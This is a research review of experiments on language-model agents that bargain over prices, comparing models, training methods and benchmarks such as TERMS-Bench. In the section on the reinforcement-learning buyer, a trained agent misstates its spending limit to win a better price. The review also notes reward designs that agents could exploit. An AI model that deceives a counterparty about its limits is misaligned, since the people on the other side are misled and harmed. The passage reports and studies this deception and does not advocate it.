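| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was a strong buyer but easily the weakest seller, keeping an average of 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two makers' models. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer, which Liang and Xu describe as the strongest performance. But Gemini's average as a buyer includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller, and Qwen3-Max's average does not. When buyers faced the same seller, Qwen3-Max always got the largest share, though its lead over Gemini was modest when GPT-5.2 was selling.

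In the transcripts, Qwen3-Max tended to quote its cost plus a margin when selling, and settled in just over two rounds. As a buyer, it drew the talks out to more than four rounds. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs.

Liang and Xu argue that these results qualify Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which more capable agents got better prices. They think the advantage that capability gives in claiming value among one maker's models does not carry over to another's. Their experiments don't test this directly, because all three models in the table are flagships, and flagships from different companies are not necessarily equally capable. If Gemini-3-Pro was the most capable of the three, its overall lead is unsurprising. A better test would pair one maker's flagship with another's baseline model, which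 Liang and Xu did not do. The table does show that the role matters. Qwen3-Max got 61% when it bought from Gemini-3-Pro and 21% when it sold to it, and no single ranking of the two models would predict both numbers.

Their inference that a more capable buyer does not necessarily earn more has a similar weakness, because each model was buying from a copy of itself. When they raised the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini earned an expected $2,782 as a buyer and GPT-5.2 only $2,059, but GPT-4o-mini also faced a weaker seller.

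### Patience as a setting

Liang and Xu also used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor in the main experiment explained the results. This method credits each factor with what it adds to a statistical model, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Capability tier accounted for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency, the fraction of the best possible surplus that the agents captured. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, and capability tier for 8%.

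These are percentages of the variation that the factors explained together, which was only 7.1% for efficiency and 15.4% for the buyer's share. Capability tier therefore explains about 5% of the total variation in efficiency, and patience about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Capability's low figure for the buyer's share is partly due to self-play, since a stronger buyer always faced an equally strong seller. The decomposition didn't include a model's maker as a factor, so it can't show that the maker matters more than capability. Patience would have explained less if the researchers had chosen values closer together than 0.4 and 0.9.

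Even so, the models responded to patience, though less than the theory predicts. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. With the values reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. According to another language model's labels of the transcripts, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in about 18% of their turns when both sides were patient, but only 9% when the buyer's patience was 0.4. The theory predicts less posing when both sides are patient.

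People are usually impatient for a reason, such as an empty warehouse, but a principal, the person or firm an agent bargains for, can set its agent's patience to any number in the instructions. Liang and Xu tested whether a principal should give its agent the true number. They kept the other side's patience at 0.9 and calculated profits using the principal's true patience. When that was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, with the true number. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower one. With a stated patience of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more. Depending on the model, the gains came from more agreements, quicker ones or better terms. When the true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if their instructions overstated it as 0.9.

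This would be hard to turn into advice because the other agent read the same number and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real supplier wouldn't know a customer's patience and could misstate its own. Liang and Xu leave to later work the case where both principals choose their numbers strategically. They also picked the best setting for each case after seeing the results, so a firm that had to choose in advance would probably gain less than their averages suggest.

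### How far the results depend on the test

The differences between makers are less stable than the main averages suggest. Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment with numerical offers only and report that the order of the makers persisted. Their figures for individual models support this only for Qwen, which still had the highest average buyer's share, at 67%. Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini. This raised OpenAI's average to 52%, above Google's 46%. OpenAI's average also rose with the higher retail price, from 40% to 53%. GPT-5.2 hardly changed in either experiment, so the tendency to favor the seller may be more a trait of that model than of OpenAI's models in general. Removing patience from the instructions did not change the original order.

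The wording of the instructions may also favor one role. The buyer's instructions have a heading about its private advantage, and the seller's have one about its information disadvantage. Liang and Xu caution that the shares reflect behavior under these prompts. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of haggling over price, nearly all models got a larger share as sellers than as buyers, so which role has the advantage can change with the test.

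The agents also knew far more than most negotiators do. Their instructions gave them the profit formulas, the retail price, the production cost and both sides' patience, leaving only the level of demand secret. A real buyer seldom knows exactly what a product costs its supplier. The experiment therefore measures only how well agents use facts they are given. Agents that have to estimate their own profit from incomplete records could make losing deals more often. Not every model family used even the facts it had. When Liang and Xu told sellers that high demand was 70% likely instead of 30%, OpenAI's and Google's sellers left the buyer a smaller share, as they should, but the buyer's share in the Qwen negotiations stayed near 70%.

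Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller might come from a setting rather than from how Alibaba trained it. Liang and Xu class it as a reasoning model but note that its transcripts showed little reasoning. Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists reasoning as off by default for the Qwen-Max series, and the company's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond Its Limits* gives the reasoning version its own model name. So the weakest seller in the study may have bargained without extended reasoning against two opponents that had it. Alibaba Cloud now lists Qwen3-Max as a legacy model, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a newer flagship. Liang and Xu expect the shares and rankings to change as makers update their models, and they advise firms to simulate the exact pairing they plan to use before letting it negotiate.

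## Five models haggling over one price, and models trained to haggle

Most of Liang and Xu's negotiations were self-play. In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, published a full tournament in which five models from 2025 played both roles in 15,000 negotiations over 600 items. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles and also closed the most deals. The team also trained two small models to haggle. One kind of training generally raised their share of the surplus but closed fewer deals, and the other did the reverse.

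### Binding offers and private limits

The items come from Craigslist and Amazon listings. One is a hair dryer that has sold for between $365.49 and $429.99. A program draws the seller's reservation price at random from 60% to 90% of the lowest past price, or $219 to $329 for the hair dryer. It draws the buyer's from a wider interval, here $146 to $436. Each agent can look up the past high and low prices but knows only its own limit. A buyer with a limit of $200 can't reach a deal with any seller of this hair dryer, but it can't be sure of that when the talks begin.

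The agents make binding offers through a separate command that takes a price, and they accept or reject with another command, because a chat message such as "I saw one for $300" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Messages are not binding. The commands let a program calculate every gain and concession without interpreting the conversation. An agent can also quit, which leaves both sides with zero. The seller always names the first price.

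Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a laptop whose seller will take no less than $900 and whose buyer will pay no more than $1,200. The seller asks $1,400. The buyer objects that this is too much for a used machine and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts, so each gains $150. The seller's opening price is 1.56 times its limit. Its concession rate is 50%, because it gives up $250 of the $500 between its opening price and its limit. The buyer's rate is 40%, because it gives up $100 of the $250 between its first offer and its limit.

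If the seller's limit is instead $1,100 and the buyer's is $850, the talks should fail. In the example, the seller asks $1,300, the buyer offers $800, both state their true limits, and the buyer quits.

### What each model got

The table gives each model's average against all five opponents. The deal rate and surplus share cover the 400 items with a bargaining range. The last two columns show how often the model itself accepted a losing deal.

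| Model | Role | Deal rate | Surplus share | Losing deals, range exists | Losing deals, no range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Buyer | 98.0% | 47.2% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| o3 | Seller | 95.6% | 77.0% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Buyer | 96.7% | 44.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller | 91.7% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Buyer | 94.0% | 34.1% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Seller | 95.2% | 57.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
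| DeepSeek-V3 | Buyer | 94.4% | 35.1% | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Seller | 92.1% | 49.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Buyer | 86.4% | 24.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller | 94.9% | 57.6% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Sellers took 63% of the surplus on average. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller's right to name the first price. The price history may also help sellers, because their limits always lie below the lowest past price. If the hair dryer sells for $365, a seller with a limit of $274 gains $91, while a buyer with a limit of $400 gains $35.

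When two models came from the same company, the stronger one got more of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21 percentage points more than the cheaper Flash as a buyer and 15 more as a seller. o3 and GPT-4.1 had the same list price, but o3, a reasoning model, led by 13 points as a buyer and 19 as a seller. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first and second in both roles, whereas Qwen3-Max did well only as a buyer in the supply contracts.

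The pairings of o3 with Flash closely resemble the invented bicycle example. The gains below are percentages of the available surplus, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. Each is the average surplus share multiplied by the deal rate, so cheap and expensive items count equally.

| Pairing | Deal rate | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash sells to Flash | 89.0% | 62.5% | 26.5% |
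| o3 sells to Flash | 91.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| Flash sells to o3 | 97.5% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| o3 sells to o3 | 99.3% | 67.2% | 32.1% |

When only the seller upgrades from Flash to o3, the pair closes a few more deals, but the buyer's gain falls by more than half. When both upgrade, both do better than when both used Flash.

These figures leave out the items with no bargaining range, where o3 as a buyer got some sellers to accept a loss. GPT-4.1 did so on 23 of the 200 items, Flash on 19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7. These three models made no losing sales on such items to any other buyer, so a test without o3 would have shown no such losses. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that weaker sellers gave in to pressure. But DeepSeek-V3, which got the smallest share of any seller, made this mistake against o3 only once, so refusing a bad deal seems to be a different skill from getting a good price.

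### Bold openings and slow concessions

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price fastest, giving up 55% of the remaining gap to its limit each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest, at 43%. For the laptop, which has a $900 limit, these averages would produce successive asking prices of $2,736, $1,726, $1,272 and $1,067 for o3, and $1,854, $1,444, $1,210 and $1,077 for Gemini. o3's cuts are much larger, but its price stays above Gemini's until the third cut.

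Bergemann and colleagues connect the high opening to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments toward it. They also compare the approach to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. A high opening leaves room to find that limit. o3 took 88% of the surplus when selling to Flash but 68% when selling to a copy of itself.

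Buyers did better when they conceded slowly. In each round, o3 gave up 47% of the gap between its last offer and its limit, the least of any buyer, and Flash gave up 67%, the most. If both opened at $950 for the laptop with a limit of $1,200, Flash would go to $1,118 and then $1,173, and o3 to $1,068 and then $1,130. A seller has little reason to cut its own price when offers rise as quickly as Flash's.

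It is less clear why Flash also closed the fewest deals. Perhaps a buyer with little room left to raise its offer can add only a few dollars the next time, and quits while the seller is still lowering its price. The published concession rates can't confirm this, because they cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The pattern also comes from only one model, since the other four buyers all conceded between 47% and 53% per round.

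Conceding slowly did lose deals for sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the second-largest share but had the lowest deal rate of any seller. The tournament therefore shows that o3's combination of tactics worked in both roles, not that tough bargaining has no downside. Nobody varied the opening offer while keeping the model the same. Telling GPT-4.1 to open at three times its limit would be an easy way to test whether the opening itself produces the gain.

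### Why cheap items are harder

Bergemann and colleagues also sorted the items into five groups by the agent's dollar limit. As a buyer, Flash got 17% of the surplus in the cheapest group and 30% in the most expensive, while o3 stayed between 44% and 50% throughout. The team attributes Flash's improvement to the wider bargaining range that a buyer with a high limit usually has, which leaves more room for mistakes. Overpaying by $8 costs a buyer 80% of a $10 range but only 20% of a $40 range. A buyer that scales its offers to the value of the item makes smaller mistakes on cheap items, so its share stays about the same.

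Flash did better on expensive items, but still not well. Steady results are not a reliable sign of skill. DeepSeek-V3's share as a buyer varied by 6.4 points between groups, about as little as o3's 6.1, and GPT-4.1 was the steadiest seller. Because the groups mix expensive items with eager buyers, sorting the cases by the width of the range would test the explanation more directly.

### Training by imitation and by reward

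The team then trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the imitation stage, the models learned to reproduce the moves of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from a filtered set of its negotiations with itself. In the reinforcement learning stage, they negotiated each case eight times with GPT-4.1 and received a score for each attempt. Training made the moves from above-average attempts more likely.

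The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column again counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Trained model | Deal rate | Surplus share | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
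| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation nearly doubled the surplus share in three of the four rows and led to fewer deals in three. The 8B buyer, the exception on deals, was so weak at first that it improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning then returned almost every number to its starting value. The results against o3-mini, which neither training stage had used, follow the same pattern. Imitation also made the buyers more consistent across prices. In the cheapest group, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%.

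In three rows, the larger share outweighed any lost deals. The 14B seller, however, refused so many worthwhile sales that its own average gain fell from 38% to 29% of the available surplus, and GPT-4.1's fell from 59% to 21%.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict to the score used in reinforcement learning:

R = 0.5F + 0.5E + 0.5C + U.

F is the fraction of messages that contain a valid command, and E is the fraction of those commands that run. C measures consistency, such as not accepting a worse offer than one the agent has already rejected. U is the agent's share of the surplus if it makes a deal, and zero otherwise. Suppose an agent is selling the bicycle, its minimum price is $60, the buyer's maximum is $100, and the agent makes no errors of form or consistency. A sale at $80 scores 2.0. Walking away scores 1.5, and so does a sale at $50, because U never goes below zero.

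Closing a deal can therefore raise the score while quitting never does, and a deal made at a loss scores no worse than a sensible refusal. This fits the 8B seller's results on items with no bargaining range. Against o3-mini, it sold at a loss in 4% of these cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The team recommends penalizing deals made at a loss, which would address the problem directly.

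The formula is a weaker explanation for the lost surplus share, because it rewards a larger share. The last column of the table roughly tracks U for the cases with a bargaining range, and reinforcement learning lowered that figure in three of the four rows, so the models got worse at something the formula rewarded. The other terms may have mattered more, since they supply up to 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points. A model could also score zero if a negotiation grew too long for its memory, which would discourage patient haggling. Early in training, about 3% of negotiations ended this way.

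### A buyer trained on its own savings

A second experiment from April 2026 also suggests that giving zero for no deal isn't the main problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the same payment for a worthwhile deal, and both its share and its deal rate rose. A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, with no person or model judging the conversation. Here it is

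R = (B − P)/|B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. If the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's surplus share. No deal earns zero. If the cost exceeds the budget, any deal earns −1, because the program stops the seller from selling below cost. A buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required format also gets −1.

The buyer was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and its opponent was an untrained copy of the same model. They had up to six rounds to agree on the price of an Amazon product. Training used 802 products, with another 128 set aside for testing, and went through four phases:

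- In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers.
- Until about round 20, it opened so low that many talks failed, and the reward stopped rising.
- Until about round 30, it raised its openings slightly and recovered the lost deals.
- By round 60, it was opening lower again while still closing about 90% of its deals.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) reports a similar dip for a model trained to sell several products. The model's deal rate fell over the first 20 training steps and later recovered.

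Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, which has a list price of $70 and costs the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget is $56. Before training, the buyer offers $50, the seller suggests $60, and the buyer then offers $56 and reveals that this is its maximum. The seller accepts, so the buyer gains nothing. After training, the buyer opens at $10. The seller says it can't go below $30, the buyer offers $25, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then offers $30 and says it can go no higher. The seller accepts, which gives the buyer 79% of the surplus. The buyer lied about its limit, since it could have paid $26 more, and the reward used in training did nothing to discourage this.

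Liu and colleagues credit the late improvement to persuasion. The trained buyer does talk more cleverly, but it also makes much lower offers, and the researchers did not test those offers without the talk. One could separate the two effects by allowing only numerical offers, as Liang and Xu's version does.

The trained buyer then bargained over the test products, as did much larger models. Rewards are averages. The trained buyer had not bargained with the GPT-5.4 seller before.

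| Buyer | Deal rate, Qwen3 seller | Reward, Qwen3 seller | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 92.0% | 0.77 | 75.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 0.40 | 91.4% | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 91.2% | 0.34 | 90.6% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on (671 billion) | 91.8% | 0.32 | 92.6% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 73.4% | 0.01 | 60.5% | −0.27 |

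The trained buyer had practiced against the Qwen3 seller, so some of its lead there could come from familiarity. But when GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen3 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward and GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer both fell by about half. The trained buyer's advantage therefore seems to be mostly general skill at this game.

The trained buyer also stayed ahead of GPT-5.4 against sellers told to beg, insult or refuse to budge. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer earned 0.70 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.38. Against the stubborn seller, the trained buyer earned only 0.12 but still closed 40% of its deals. The paper gives two different figures for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and stubborn sellers, but the trained buyer is well ahead of both.

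### What the other side loses

The reward counts only the buyer's gain, so it can rise while the buyer's and seller's combined gain falls. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of its deals and kept about 41% of the available surplus, which leaves roughly 34% for the seller. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer, the pair closed 91% of deals, with about 18% of the surplus going to the buyer and 73% to the seller. The trained buyer gained 23 points more than GPT-5.4 did, the seller gained 39 points less, and about 16 points of surplus were lost because more talks failed. These estimates ignore penalties and any cases without a bargaining range.

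Training the buyer increased the total surplus and raised its deal rate with the Qwen3 seller from 73% to 92%, but the seller's share of the available surplus fell from about 56% to 15%. A shop that faced many such buyers would probably raise its prices or stop haggling, but the seller in this experiment never adapts.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, measured how much both sides gained from training the seller. They trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters, to negotiate as sellers over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. Each side could concede on one term in return for a better result on another, but the reward again counted only the seller's result, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal. The buyers in the test were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

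The effect on the total depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At the lower rate, the buyer lost 0.88 points for every point the 12B seller gained and 0.93 for every point the 31B seller gained, so the total barely changed. At three times that rate, the buyer lost only 0.55 and 0.48 points per point gained, and the total rose somewhat. Training on one side's profit can therefore still create value, but most of these two sellers' gains came from terms such as price, where the parties' interests conflict.

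Bold openings appeared here too. At the higher rate, the 31B seller named contract terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation, compared with 26% before training. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller with three potential buyers held its list price of $34.99 for the first three turns and took 85% of the gap between its cost and that price. But a bold opening isn't always necessary. The 4.5-billion-parameter Gemma seller, which gained the most from training of the Gemma sellers, named terms at the start in only 21% of its negotiations.

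At the lower learning rate, larger models gained more from training. The smallest seller improved by 0.001 points and the largest by 0.078, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, and the two smallest models have a different design from the others. After training at the higher rate, the 12B model outscored Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra as a seller, though it had already matched them before training.

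When trained at ten times the lower learning rate, the smallest seller improved on average, but its skill was narrow. It scored 0.175 points higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, and all its training opponents had been GPT models.

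## TERMS-Bench: haggling with a scripted opponent

When two language models haggle, one may get a good price because it bargained well or because the other bargained badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed this ambiguity by replacing the second model with a program whose rules and hidden limits they knew. Most of the team, including first author Erica Zhang, are at Stanford, and a different group ran the thirty-model study. Twelve of the 13 models in their test, *TERMS-Bench* (May 2026), were current at the time, and all twelve closed at least 95% of the deals worth closing. They differed much more on price, with the best taking 69% of the available surplus and the worst 52%.

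### One negotiation

The agent plays buyer or seller and has up to ten rounds to agree with a scripted opponent on a price between $0 and $100. It knows its own reservation price but doesn't know the opponent's reservation price, urgency (between 0 and 1) or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas determine when the opponent accepts, how far it concedes and whether it leaves. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

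In one logged negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 is the seller, with a minimum price of $49.60, and the scripted buyer's maximum is $82.60. Claude asks for $88 and calls this a fair start. It lowers its price to $83 in the second round and $79 in the fourth, when it points out that the two sides are less than a dollar apart. The buyer accepts, so Claude gains $29.40 of the $33 between the two limits, or 89%.

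The buyer could not have accepted $88 or $83, because both were above its limit. It accepts a price within its limit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). For a neutral buyer, g is roughly

6(L − p)/100 + u − 2(1 − √(k/10)),

where L is the buyer's limit, p the price, u its urgency and k the round. Smaller terms respond to how firmly or quickly the agent has been moving. If this buyer was neutral and had an urgency of 0.5, it had about a 50% chance of accepting $79 in the fourth round. At $70 the chance would have been 63%. Giving up another $9 would have bought Claude little.

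### Three regimes and six families

Each model plays 1,800 negotiations, 600 in each of three regimes. In the overlap regime, a bargaining range exists. The urgency-shift regime keeps the same limits and range but gives the scripted opponent a higher urgency setting. In the no-deal regime, no bargaining range exists. The model faces six families of opponents in each regime.

| Family | How it sets prices | What its messages convey |
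|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly by its own limit, urgency and stance | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Nothing about its stance |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Nothing about its stance |
| Stochastic | Adds large random movements | Weak, unreliable hints |
| Adversarial | Usually aggressive, and exploits quick concessions | Constant pressure |

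The main score is surplus efficiency, which covers the 1,200 negotiations with a bargaining range:

SE = average of (agent's gain)/(buyer's limit − seller's limit).

A failed negotiation counts as zero and a losing deal as a negative number, so the score is again the deal rate multiplied by the agent's average share of completed deals. The program gets the rest of each deal, so its average share across all negotiations is the deal rate minus the agent's score. The last column below gives the program's average.

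| Agent | Deal rate | Share of completed deals | Surplus efficiency | Left to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.299 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.358 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 | 0.357 |
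| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.378 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.390 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.463 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.333 |
| Fixed concession, 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.612 |
| Fixed concession, 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 | 0.655 |
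| Fixed concession, 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 | 0.649 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Doubao helps both sides because far fewer negotiations fail. Replacing Doubao with Claude Opus 4.6 raises the agent's score by 0.17 but lowers the scripted opponent's by 0.18. Once a model closes nearly every worthwhile deal, it can improve its score only by taking more from the other side.

The bottom three rows are simple programs that move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. All three beat GPT-4o-mini, which walked away from nearly half of the worthwhile deals. The 1% program's results show that stubbornness alone earns little. The opponent almost never accepted the program's offers, so the program made nearly all its deals by accepting the opponent's price.

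Of the twelve strong models, GLM-5.1 got the largest share per deal but closed the fewest deals. When some price was acceptable to both sides, it always reached agreement as a buyer but only 90% of the time as a seller. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents running an online business, similarly reports that the agents that capture the most surplus per deal occasionally hold out until the talks collapse.

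In 24 of the 600 no-deal cases, GLM also offered a price that would have lost it money, which the team calls a critical violation. None of these offers led to a deal, because they were still outside the program's limit, but a more flexible opponent might have accepted some of them. Qwen3.6-Plus did this in 37 cases and Grok in 27, and only Qwen made a losing deal, once. GPT-4o-mini never broke its stated limit, but 33% of its deals lost money in a commercial version of the test, where it had to work out the limit from a resale price and costs. That is close to the 36% in its supply contracts, where it also had to work out its own profit.

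### Hints that didn't help

Candid and Taciturn opponents use the same pricing rules, and so do Expressive and Strategic ones. This let Erica Zhang and colleagues test whether agents benefit from messages that hint at the opponent's stance. All 13 models earned less when the messages contained such hints. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically clear for nine models. When the team removed the messages in the overlap regime, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok each gained 4 percentage points on completed deals.

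The team's explanation is that agents concede too much to a friendly opponent and react badly to a pushy one. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of information from that of tone, because only the informative messages sound warm or tense, while the uninformative ones are all matter-of-fact. The effect also shrank for all 11 models the team retested on Amazon products, where agents could see past prices, so tone may matter most when an agent has little other information.

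In every round, the agents also estimated the program's limit, urgency and stance. The strong models' combined error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. Some of this could be selection, since negotiations with easy opponents end early and leave only the hard ones in later rounds. But the models' guesses about stance were poor overall. TERMS-Bench grades these guesses with a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. An agent that always gave each stance a one-third chance would score 0.333. The ten models with published figures scored between 0.324 and 0.364, so they had learned almost nothing about stance. Grok had the smallest combined error but came ninth on surplus efficiency.

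### Revealing the opponent's secrets

A poor guess matters only if a better one would have led to a better price. TERMS-Bench tested this by telling two models progressively more about the program. The table gives their surplus efficiency without messages.

| What the agent knows | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Only the offers and responses | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| Also the program's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
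| Also its family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its reservation price | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-4o-mini acts poorly on the information it has. Even when it had the other side's exact limit, it closed only about 59% of the worthwhile deals and kept 31% of the surplus in those. GPT-5 could use the limit almost perfectly by offering a price just inside it. Everything else it learned was worth only 0.08, which suggests that better guesses about stance and urgency would not have helped much.

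GPT-5's jump at the last step doesn't prove that it had reasoned badly before. The scripted opponent randomizes how far from its limit it opens, so even a perfect reasoner would remain unsure of the limit. In a related test, the team gave models the probabilities that such a reasoner would assign to each possible opponent. They measured the benefit as a share of the gap between a model's normal result and the result of a reference program that calculates its moves. The probabilities closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok. Telling the models which opponent they faced closed a further 130%, 53% and 82%, respectively. The team concludes that uncertainty holds back the strongest agents more than faulty inference does. That conclusion is plausible, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether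 the reference program knows the opponent's limit.

Better tactics can recover some of the loss without any secret information. An automatic optimizer rewrote GPT-5's instructions after practice on 72 cases. The final advice was to open boldly and then make small, shrinking concessions. GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776 on 1,800 test cases, although it closed fewer deals. It was using low reasoning effort, so it might benefit less at higher settings.

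### Does the ranking follow general strength?

GPT-4o-mini probably came last because it is a weaker model in general. It is the oldest of the 13 models and the only one without a reasoning mode, while the others used their highest reasoning setting. Among the strong models, rank follows general strength less closely. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.075, but Claude Opus 4.6 beat the newer Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.034. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did as well as Google's much more prominent Gemini 3.1 Pro.

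The models' ranking also depends on how hard the cases are. In the hardest fifth, where the ranges are usually narrow and the opponents tougher, Gemini and Gemma had the best scores, 0.51 and 0.48. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to fifth and GLM to ninth.

On the Amazon products, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order), but the gaps between their scores grew. Gemini gained 0.03, while Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus each lost about 0.1. The team concludes that realistic prices amplify differences in capability, but it sorted the models by their score on the original test. The results therefore show that better hagglers coped better with the new prices, but not necessarily that more capable models did.

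### What the script leaves out

Comparisons between models are much cleaner with a scripted opponent than in a live round-robin tournament, because anyone can rerun a case from its random seed or test a new model later against the same opponents.

But the program is much easier to exploit than a person. By the formula above, a neutral buyer with an urgency of 0.5 has a 30% chance of accepting a first offer that leaves it no gain. A seller that knew the buyer's limit and asked for exactly that price every round would get it 99.9% of the time. Unlike the people in the 2017 experiment, the program can walk out only from the fifth round on, and only if the offer is outside its limit. This helps explain how GPT-5 reached 0.967.

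A strong opponent could also notice that an agent always opens high and so discount its first offer, or it could bluff about its own limit to see whether the agent concedes. The program reacts to recent concessions, but always by the same formulas. An agent might therefore improve its score by learning those formulas without doing much better against an opponent that changes its approach.

The score also doesn't account for any downside to pushing too hard, because the opponent isn't a real person or firm. An agent would get the maximum score by leaving the opponent with nothing. In an extended version, seven models bought from the same pool of five suppliers over 50 periods, starting with $100. Five of the models finished with between $380 and $443 on average. The agents could remember earlier deals but the suppliers could not, so no supplier raised its prices for a buyer that had bargained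 hard with it before.

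## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents trading for real people

The agents in TERMS-Bench are told their own side's limit to the cent, but an agent that works for a person first has to learn what that person wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such agents with real belongings and real money. For one week in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models traded on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In test markets that mixed two models, people with the stronger model made more deals at better prices, and a survey found little sign that people with the weaker model noticed their disadvantage.

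### Four copies of one market

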